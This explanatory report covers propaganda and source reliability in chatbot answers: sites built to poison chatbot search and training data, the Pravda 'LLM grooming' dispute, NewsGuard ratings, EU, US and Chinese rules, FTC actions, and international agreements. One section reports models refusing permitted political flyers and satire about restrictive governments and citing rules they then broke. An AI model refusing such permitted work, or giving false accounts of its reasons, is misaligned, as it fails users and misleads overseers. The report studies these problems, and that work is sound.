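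The Washington Post examined the Ballot Brief, an election site that one man built with AI to influence chatbots' answers. ChatGPT cited it in 22% of answers about the election and Copilot in 75%, according to a passage quoted in *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude* (Werdmuller, 2026). Claude at first relied on voter guides from non-profits, but in a second round of tests it often linked to the Ballot Brief. An audit of live search can therefore go out of date even without a new crawl or an announced new model.

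Governments can pay for such sites too. Columbia Journalism Review's *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?* describes a supposed American think tank whose website published a hundred reports in nine days to make chatbots' answers more favourable to Israel. A researcher at the Quincy Institute, a foreign policy think tank, traced the site to an advertising firm that the Israeli government had paid nearly a million dollars through subcontracts. The column does not report how often chatbots used the material.

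### NewsGuard scores beside the links

In May 2026 NewsGuard (2026) announced that its browser extension now shows a reliability score next to each source that ChatGPT or Gemini cites. OpenAI and Google did not build the scores into their chatbots, so users have to install the extension themselves. It costs $4.95 a month after a two-week trial. For example, when ChatGPT cited the Russian state news agency TASS in an answer about Ukrainian border crossings, the extension displayed TASS's score of 15 out of 100.

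The extension works after the chatbot has chosen its sources, so it doesn't change the search or the answer. It covers more than 13,000 sites, but a new site may have no score. It also can't detect when an answer misreports a well-rated page. Yang found that users ignored source quality, but those users saw no ratings, so the finding doesn't show whether the scores would help.

### The dispute over the Pravda network

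The Pravda network is a group of pro-Russian websites that published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a report on an open language model. NewsGuard describes the network as based in Moscow and argues that it aims to influence chatbots rather than human readers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). Critics and supporters of this theory call the tactic "LLM grooming". Under this theory, the network's operators publish so many copies of a claim that crawlers put them into training data or search engines return them to chatbots. In March 2025 NewsGuard reported that ten leading chatbots had repeated the network's false claims in 33% of their answers.

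A month later, researchers tested the theory on ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review), they reported that only 5% of answers supported a false claim and 8% linked to a Pravda site. They attributed these answers to "data voids", subjects that reliable sources have hardly covered, so a search finds little except propaganda.

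The two tests differed in their questions and counting rules. Five of the researchers' 13 prompts came from NewsGuard, three concerned well-known claims that major media had debunked, and five closely followed obscure Pravda stories. The researchers criticise NewsGuard for choosing obscure prompts designed to evade safety filters, for not publishing its full set of prompts, and for counting answers that repeated a claim together with answers that flagged it as disinformation. They counted an answer as a failure only if it confirmed the false claim.

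A newer test by NPR and NewsGuard, from July 2026, was stricter. An answer counted as a debunk only if it rejected the claim at the start, analysed it accurately and reached the right conclusion. NPR counted all other answers, including muddled ones, as failures.

| | NewsGuard, March 2025 | *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, April 2025 | NPR and NewsGuard, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 | 6 |
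| Claims | From the Pravda network | From the Pravda network | From Russia, China and Iran |
| Counted as a failure | Repeating a claim; critics say also some flagged claims | Confirming a claim | Anything short of a clear debunk |
| Failures | 33% | 5% | About 25% |

Meta AI was asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment. Its answer attributed the story to the magazine Le Point, which had never published it, and added in the sixth paragraph that Meta AI could find no official confirmation. NPR did not count this as a debunk, but a reviewer checking only for answers that confirm a false claim might have passed it.

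The 5% average is also less certain than it would be if the study's 416 answers were independent. The researchers put the same 13 prompts to each chatbot eight times, four times in each of two cities, and most chatbots gave nearly the same verdict every time. Gemini supported a false claim in 13.5% of its answers in each city, accounting for 14 of the 21 failures. A different choice of prompts or chatbots could have changed the average considerably.

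The evidence for data voids is stronger. All 34 answers that linked to Pravda sites came from NewsGuard's prompts or the researchers' own obscure ones, and none came from the three prompts about well-known claims. But this doesn't rule out grooming. A network that publishes millions of articles will have the most influence where nobody else has written anything, and the researchers accept that propagandists can create such gaps on purpose. The test also can't show whether Pravda's text has affected the models' weights. TildeOpen's developers removed the network's sites from their training corpus, which stops the sites from influencing the model through training but not through live search.

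No figure from 2026 covers only the Pravda network. NewsGuard regularly tests chatbots on false claims about the news in general. The share of claims that chatbots repeated rose from 18% in August 2024 to 35% a year later (NewsGuard (2025)), and was 28.79% in May 2026. NewsGuard attributes the earlier increase to live search and to companies' efforts to make chatbots decline fewer questions. In an audit that the Social Science Research Council describes, chatbots failed on 55% of NewsGuard's questions in Russian, 43% in English and 34% in French.

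To compare search engines with chatbots, NPR gave four search engines the same 30 questions and counted a failure when the only relevant links on the first page repeated the false claim. Chatbots, which were counted as failing when their answers did nothing to challenge the claim, failed less often than the search engines. However, one of the four engines was Russia's Yandex, which may have raised the search engines' average failure rate. The AI summaries above search results failed more often than the links, and Bing's summaries failed to debunk the claims most of the time.

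NPR also cites a working paper by Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich, which found that AI tools give more false answers when doubtful sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. This is often the case just after a false story appears. On October 20, 2026, a video probably made with AI falsely accused James Talarico, a candidate for the US Senate in Texas, of misconduct. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* reports that Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated falsehoods from the video, which researchers linked to Russia.

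## Why governments disagree about reliable sources

A developer who wants to keep propaganda out of a chatbot's training data or search results might look at which outlets governments exclude. Several governments ban or block news outlets, but they often exclude each other's.

| Outlet | At home | Abroad |
|---|---|---|
| RT | The Russian state funds and controls it | The EU banned it in March 2022, and Britain revoked its broadcasting licence the same month |
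| BBC | Independent public broadcaster in Britain | China took BBC World News off the air in February 2021, and Russia blocked the BBC's website in March 2022 |
| Al Jazeera | Qatar's government funds it | Israel closed its offices and banned its broadcasts in May 2024, while viewers in the EU can watch it |

The EU objected to the Kremlin's control of RT and to its support for the invasion of Ukraine. China's regulator accused BBC World News of breaking rules that require news to be truthful and fair and not harm the national interest. The regulator acted a week after Britain revoked the licence of China's state broadcaster CGTN, so accuracy may not have been the main reason.

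In May 2024 the EU banned four more outlets that it linked to the Kremlin. Russia retaliated in June by blocking 81 outlets from EU countries, including Le Monde, Der Spiegel and El País. A developer who dropped every site that any government blocks would lose much of Europe's quality press along with RT.

### Banned and protected outlets in the European Union

The EU banned RT and another Russian state outlet, Sputnik, as part of its sanctions against Russia. Regulation 2022/350, which the member states' governments adopted on March 1, 2022, forbids companies to broadcast the outlets' content or help others broadcast it, whether by cable, satellite or internet. The authorities don't have to show that a particular report is false, so the ban covers accurate reports as well as false ones. RT's French branch challenged the ban, but the EU's General Court upheld it in July 2022, partly because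 it was temporary and reversible. The sanctions lapse unless the member states renew them every six months.

The regulation is older than ChatGPT and doesn't mention chatbots or training data. In March 2022 the European Commission told Google that search engines had to remove the banned outlets from their results in the EU. By that reasoning, a chatbot that finds an RT article and links to it would probably break the ban too. Training a model on old RT pages is harder to describe as broadcasting, because the model writes new text and doesn't cite the pages it was trained on.

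Another EU law gives news outlets some protection against having their content removed. Article 18 of the European Media Freedom Act, which has applied since August 2025, lets an outlet declare itself a media service to a very large online platform such as Facebook or YouTube. The outlet has to disclose its owners and be editorially independent of governments and political parties inside and outside the EU. It also has to answer to a media regulator or follow a widely recognised code of editorial standards, and a human must review any AI-generated content. A platform that accepts the declaration normally has to explain its reasons and give the outlet 24 hours to reply before removing or restricting the outlet's content for breaking the platform's rules.

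Critics call this rule the "media privilege" because ordinary users get no such notice. Whether an outlet qualifies depends on its independence and procedures, not its accuracy, so a careless newspaper can qualify if it is independent, but a state-controlled one can't, even if it is careful. The rule applies only to platforms, so a developer that drops a newspaper from its training data doesn't have to warn the newspaper.

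The EU's AI Act requires providers to summarize their training data, but the summaries don't have to assess whether sources are reliable. A provider can include RT in its list of domains and still comply. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the summary requirement with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

### American rules against ideological answers

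The United States regulates some chatbot answers, but not the sources behind them. In July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which applies to language models that federal agencies buy. Its "truth-seeking" principle requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and admit uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Its "ideological neutrality" principle forbids models from manipulating answers in favour of dogmas, and the order's main example of a dogma is diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). Developers may not intentionally build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can easily see them.

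The order doesn't define reliable information. In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to write both principles into their contracts and to update their purchasing rules by March 2026. Vendors mainly have to supply documents, such as a description of the model, and give users a way to report bad answers. A vendor that breaks the terms can lose the contract and may have to pay to remove its model.

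The word "intentionally" matters because a corpus can have a slant that nobody chose. Ceron and colleagues found more left-leaning than right-leaning documents in every training set they examined. A developer who left that imbalance alone would not have encoded it intentionally, but correcting it would require a deliberate political judgement about the right balance.

In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American competition and consumer law, proposed applying a similar idea to the whole market. According to Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026), the proposal addresses the "suppression of accuracy" in AI systems under Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. It responds to a December 2025 executive order about state laws that make developers alter their models' answers.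 The FTC (2026) cites Colorado's AI law as an example, arguing that the law appears to force companies to promote the state's ideology and that federal law overrides it where the two conflict.

Groups that rarely agree objected to the proposal. The Washington Legal Foundation, which usually defends businesses against regulation, argued that the FTC could punish a company for advertising its model as superior if officials found the model's answers insufficiently supported. In *WLF Urges FTC to Withdraw Unconstitutional “Ideological Bias” Proposal* (2026), one of its lawyers warned of a "Federal Truth Commission". In *FTC's Artificial Intelligence 'Policy Statement' Is Latest White House Effort* (2026), the progressive media group Free Press also called the plan an unconstitutional attempt to police speech. The FTC has a stronger case when a company breaks a specific promise to customers, such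 as that its chatbot cites only peer-reviewed research, than when officials dispute an answer about history. To dispute such an answer, the agency would need its own view of which sources are right.

### The FTC's case against shared ratings

The FTC had already acted against the use of reliability ratings in advertising. Software places an average online advertising campaign on 44,000 websites, according to NewsGuard's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), so brands buy ratings to avoid funding hoaxes or propaganda. In 2019 the American insurer GEICO was unintentionally the largest advertiser on Sputnik's website.

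In May 2025 the FTC sent NewsGuard a civil investigative demand, an order for records that works like a subpoena. Its 31 requests went back to January 2018 and covered material such as rating methods, customer lists and finances. The FTC was investigating whether advertisers and agencies had illegally agreed to boycott certain publishers. NewsGuard produced 41,183 pages, and the agency narrowed the demand in January 2026. NewsGuard then asked it to cancel the rest and sued in February.

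Meanwhile, the FTC had used a merger to restrict how ratings are used. The advertising group Omnicom wanted to buy its rival Interpublic, and the FTC's *Decision and Order* of September 2025 sets the conditions. For ten years, when Omnicom buys advertising space in the United States, it may not choose between publishers on the basis of:

- their political or ideological viewpoints, including viewpoints on whether news reporting is accurate
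- whether they follow journalistic standards set by a third party
- their commitment to DEI

The ban covers lists of publishers to avoid, lists of publishers to prefer, and ratings. It does not cover fraudulent content. Omnicom may still use a list that a particular client expressly asks for, but it may not offer that list to anyone else. Omnicom settled without admitting it had broken the law.

In April 2026 the agencies WPP, Publicis and Dentsu agreed to similar orders. Havas followed, putting all of the industry's "Big Six" under such restrictions, according to the FTC. A federal court has approved these four orders.

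The FTC presents this as ordinary competition law. In its view, advertising agencies should compete to offer each client the best protection at the lowest price. It alleges that they instead agreed from 2018 on a common "Brand Safety Floor" through two trade associations, and that any site below it risked losing its advertising. The complaint also accuses NewsGuard and the Global Disinformation Index, a British organisation that rates news sites, of using the label "misinformation" to cut off funding for disfavoured political views.

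This argument is serious if the agencies agreed on one standard, because a publisher that disputed its rating could not find another large agency with a different policy. But the Omnicom order goes further than the alleged offence. It bars the company from relying on such ratings by default, even if it chooses them independently and every competitor chooses different ones. The FTC justifies the order as a way to reduce the risk of coordination after the merger.

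NewsGuard argues that its ratings are journalism, which the First Amendment to the US Constitution protects from government interference. In its view, the government would have no right to correct the ratings even if they were biased. It calls the Omnicom order a blacklist, although the order doesn't name NewsGuard and lets individual advertisers keep using its ratings. The order could still have a large effect, since each advertiser now has to ask for the ratings itself. According to the R Street Institute's *A First Amendment Win*, a commentary that sides with NewsGuard, the first draft of the order did not restrict the use of ratings. Newsmax, which NewsGuard rates poorly, had asked for the restriction in a 14-page comment.

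NewsGuard cites statements by FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson as evidence that the agency was retaliating. In November 2024, before he became chairman, Ferguson accused the company of leading "collusive ad-boycotts" to censor conservative media. In April 2025, according to the complaint, he spoke of using the agency's coercive power to make online publishers "Do what we say".

In *Order Denying Petition to Quash Civil Investigative Demand*, Ferguson replied that officials often announce their enforcement priorities. He pointed out that the NewsGuard demand was one of 17 outstanding and that the other recipients had not engaged in the same speech as NewsGuard. He also argued that the demand had not led NewsGuard to change anything it published. NewsGuard had put its legal costs at more than 28% of its revenue from the advertising services under investigation, but Ferguson considered such costs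 a normal part of any investigation.

An agency can run a genuine investigation and still include a critic for the wrong reason, so the number of recipients isn't enough to establish the FTC's motive. Media Matters, a left-leaning media watchdog that had received a similar demand, persuaded a federal judge to block it. The FTC appealed, then settled in May 2026 by withdrawing the demand and promising not to issue a comparable one, according to Mondaq's *FTC Settles With Watchdog Journalism Non Profit Media Matters For America*. The FTC had already withdrawn its demand to the Global Disinformation Index.

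NewsGuard has not won such a ruling. The FTC dropped its demand for records in April 2026, saying the settlement with the three agencies had resolved the matter, according to U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings*. NewsGuard replied that the settlement made things worse because more agencies now had to stop using ratings by default. Its co-chief executive Gordon Crovitz said it would keep fighting the Omnicom condition, according to MediaPost's *FTC Withdraws Demand For Information From NewsGuard*. Judge Dabney Friedrich refused a preliminary injunction because NewsGuard had not shown irreparable harm, but she left open whether the restrictions are constitutional.

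NewsGuard appealed, and the federal appeals court in Washington heard the case on October 6, 2026. The judges asked NewsGuard's lawyer what harm the FTC's actions had caused, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders*. The lawyer argued that the First Amendment restrains the government and protects private organisations, according to MediaPost's *NewsGuard Presses Bid To Block FTC From Enforcing Omnicom-IPG Merger Condition* (2026).

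The orders don't stop AI companies from using ratings, but they may affect these companies indirectly. A rating company that loses advertising customers has less money to review sites, and an AI company may avoid ratings that could draw a regulator's attention.

An earlier case shows why courts are unlikely to settle which ratings are correct. Consortium News, a left-leaning site with a low NewsGuard score, sued the company for defamation. A federal court in New York dismissed the suit in March 2025 because it considered the ratings protected editorial opinion. The ruling gives NewsGuard strong legal protection, but it also means that other countries would not have to accept a score as fact.

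### Chinese rules on training data

China directly regulates the training data of generative AI services offered to the public on the mainland. Its Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, require developers to use data from lawful sources and take steps to make it more truthful, accurate, objective and diverse. They also require generated content to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that calls for overthrowing the political system or harms the country's image.

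A Chinese technical standard describes how companies can check their sources. The first version appeared in February 2024, and a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, replaced it in November 2025. Before collecting text from a source, a company examines a random sample. If more than 5% of the sample is "illegal or unhealthy" information, the company should not use the source. If the source passes, the company collects the text and checks it again. The standard is formally voluntary, but companies must pass a security assessment before they offer a chatbot to the public, and officials judge them by the standard.

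Like a NewsGuard score, this test can exclude a whole source, but it counts different faults. A newspaper is excluded if at least 11 articles in a sample of 200 fall into forbidden categories, which include pornography, rumours that disturb public order, and material that undermines national unity. A newspaper could therefore be excluded for accurate reports about Tibetan independence protests, while a state newspaper that printed as many flattering exaggerations might pass.

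The standard also limits how far a chatbot can avoid political subjects. Developers need one set of test questions that the model should refuse and another that it should answer. It should refuse at least 95% of the first set and at most 5% of the second. The second set has to include questions about China's political system, history and national heroes, so the model can't pass by refusing to discuss politics and has to give answers that officials accept.

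In China, websites licensed to republish news may take it only from a list of approved outlets kept by the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The October 2021 list had 1,358 outlets, about four times as many as the previous one, but dropped Caixin, a business magazine known for its investigations. The list doesn't restrict training data to these outlets, but it can still affect that data, because Chinese news sites that obey it copy the same approved reports and crawlers then collect the copies.

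In China, an approved source is one that the authorities supervise. Under the European Media Freedom Act, an outlet supervised in this way would not qualify for protection.

### Models that decline to criticise

Speech laws may affect chatbot answers in countries where those laws don't apply. In March 2026, researchers for the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, tested ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. The Board published the results in *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026).

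The researchers compared five places that actively punish criticism of the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) with five that don't (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, Britain and the United States). For each place, they chose four targets: an office such as "the King", a named person, a governing institution or party, and the government in general. They asked each model five times for a protest flyer and five times for a satirical limerick about each target.

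The models refused 34% of these requests for the restrictive countries and 14% for the permissive ones, with up to 2,000 requests in each group. As an example, *AI chatbots are at risk of spreading government restrictions on online speech* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that Claude would write a pamphlet against Donald Trump or King Charles but not against Thailand's king, Saudi Arabia's crown prince or China's leader.

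The models often gave reasons for refusing. The researchers rightly treat these as unreliable, because a model can produce a plausible explanation without any record of what caused the refusal. Gemini 3 Pro cited Thailand's law against insulting the monarchy. Other models claimed to have a rule against criticising named leaders, then criticised leaders of permissive countries by name.

Three other prompts were yes-or-no questions of opinion, such as whether to support a government or join a protest against it. The models refused to answer these about equally often for both groups of countries. When they answered, they were more likely to support the permissive governments and more likely to advise against protesting in the restrictive countries. They usually justified that advice by citing the legal danger to the protester rather than by praising the government.

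That pattern suggests a more innocent explanation for some of the refused flyers. The prompt began by saying there was a protest in the country, so a model could reasonably assume that the user was there and at risk. The researchers sent the requests from an Australian internet address to show that foreign users are affected, but they used a programming interface, and the models probably couldn't see the address. Concern for a protester's safety is a weaker reason to refuse a limerick than a flyer.

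All the prompts were in English, so the gap between languages that Waight and colleagues found can't explain the result. The Oversight Board could not determine the cause, but it suggests slanted training data, post-training, deliberate restrictions or a mixture of these. The small sample of ten hand-picked countries is a bigger concern than the automatic classification of refusals, which matched human judgement 97% of the time. Repeating a prompt 50 times for one country doesn't make up for having so few countries. The countries with restrictive speech laws also differ from the others in other ways.

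*Chilling Political Dissent* (Calvert, 2026), a commentary for the American Enterprise Institute, contrasts the study with the FTC's proposal of the same month. Calvert considers the refusals a real problem but finds the FTC's account of companies secretly distorting facts speculative. Because the refusals concern foreign governments, a purely domestic rule about "ideological" answers could easily miss them.

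### What international texts require

Many governments have endorsed the idea of reliable information, though none of the main international texts creates a binding duty to use particular sources.

| Text | Who accepted it | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| International Partnership for Information and Democracy (2019) | More than 50 states, but not China or Russia | Platforms should be politically neutral and promote reliable information |
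| UNESCO Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence (2021) | All 193 UNESCO members at the time, including China and Russia | Governments should ensure that AI companies respect free expression and access to information |
| UN Global Principles for Information Integrity (2024) | The UN Secretary-General issued them, and no state had to sign | Companies should be open about their systems, advertisers should avoid funding harmful content, and governments should protect independent media |
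| Global Digital Compact (2024) | The UN General Assembly adopted it without a vote | Governments should strengthen independent and public media, and AI companies should build safeguards into training |

UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, won wide agreement partly by letting each government decide how to apply the text. The United States was not a member in 2021, rejoined in 2023, and is due to leave again at the end of December 2026.

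The UN principles also conflict with recent American policy. They encourage advertisers to check where their money goes, while the FTC's orders forbid the largest agencies from using journalistic standards to do this unless a client asks. The two could coexist if every advertiser made its own choice, but small advertisers depend on their agencies for this research.

Only the 2019 partnership comes close to defining reliability. It treats information as reliable if people gather, process and publish it freely and independently and compare several sources, in a media landscape with many viewpoints. This definition covers information rather than outlets, and part of it depends on the country instead of the newsroom. A newspaper in a country without press freedom could therefore check every fact and still fail the test. China could hardly accept the definition without rejecting its own list of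 approved sources.

Reporters Without Borders and other organisations founded the Forum on Information and Democracy to put the partnership into practice. The Forum has made more specific proposals for AI. In a 2024 report, it recommended a certification scheme for AI companies, modelled on Fairtrade, and a public process to set rules for the origin and selection of training data. The criteria would be negotiated later.

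### Four possible agreements

A single world list of reliable outlets would be the easiest tool for developers and the hardest to negotiate. Suppose each government could veto outlets, and each vetoed a random share v of them. If n governments took part, the share left would be

share left = (1 − v)^n

If each government vetoed 10% of outlets at random from a shared list of reliable sources, ten governments would leave 35% of the outlets and 50 would leave 0.5%. Real vetoes would overlap more, since many governments object to the same outlets, so more outlets would remain. But the list would lose the outlets that some government most wants to silence, such as those that investigate corruption. A majority vote would avoid vetoes, but rival governments would then have to accept a list that excluded their own media. A shared list seems realistic only for material with little political value,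 such as retracted scientific papers.

A standard for procedures would require governments to agree on how newsrooms should work instead of which newsrooms are good. Such talks are possible, since RT and the BBC both helped draft the rules of the Journalism Trust Initiative, which certifies outlets that follow set procedures. The main obstacle is editorial independence. Governments that control their media have little reason to sign a standard that requires it, but without that requirement a propaganda outlet could pass by naming its owner and printing corrections. Governments might still agree on a narrower set of facts that every outlet should publish, such as its owner, funding and corrections. They would also have to let foreign auditors check those facts, which states that expel foreign reporters would be reluctant to do.

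Governments would need to agree on less if there were competing ratings, because each developer or user could choose a rater. Governments would only have to tolerate raters they dislike and not punish companies for using them. The FTC says it wants advertisers to be able to choose between different standards, which is compatible with this approach, but its orders are less compatible because they forbid advertising agencies to adopt any such rating as their own default. Combining the ratings would hide the disagreement. If a Russian rater gave RT 90 points and an American one gave it 10, the average of 50 would describe neither view, so a chatbot would do better to show both scores. However, many languages have hardly any raters to choose from.

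Disclosure alone would require the least trust. Developers would publish which sites they used, how much text came from each and which filters they applied, and anyone could judge the list by their own standards. Governments would have to allow publication even when it revealed how much of their own media was in the training data, or which subjects developers had removed to comply with their laws. They would also need auditors whom both sides accept, because nobody can check a published list without access to the training data. The EU's summaries are a first version of this kind of disclosure, but a list of domains doesn't show where other sites have copied official text.

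The Oversight Board recommends that companies publish the government requests that affect their models' answers, tell users when a law or official pressure has shaped a refusal, and name the country. A company can do this only if the government allows it to reveal the request and the company knows why its model refused.

Developers can also reduce the distortion caused by repetition without international agreement. Carlos Carrasco-Farré, a researcher at Esade Business School in Barcelona, told the Associated Press that developers could avoid treating thousands of copies of the same state narrative as thousands of independent voices. Software can detect much of this copying by comparing the wording of pages, and can apply the same rule to a Chinese editorial, a Russian news report and an American press release.
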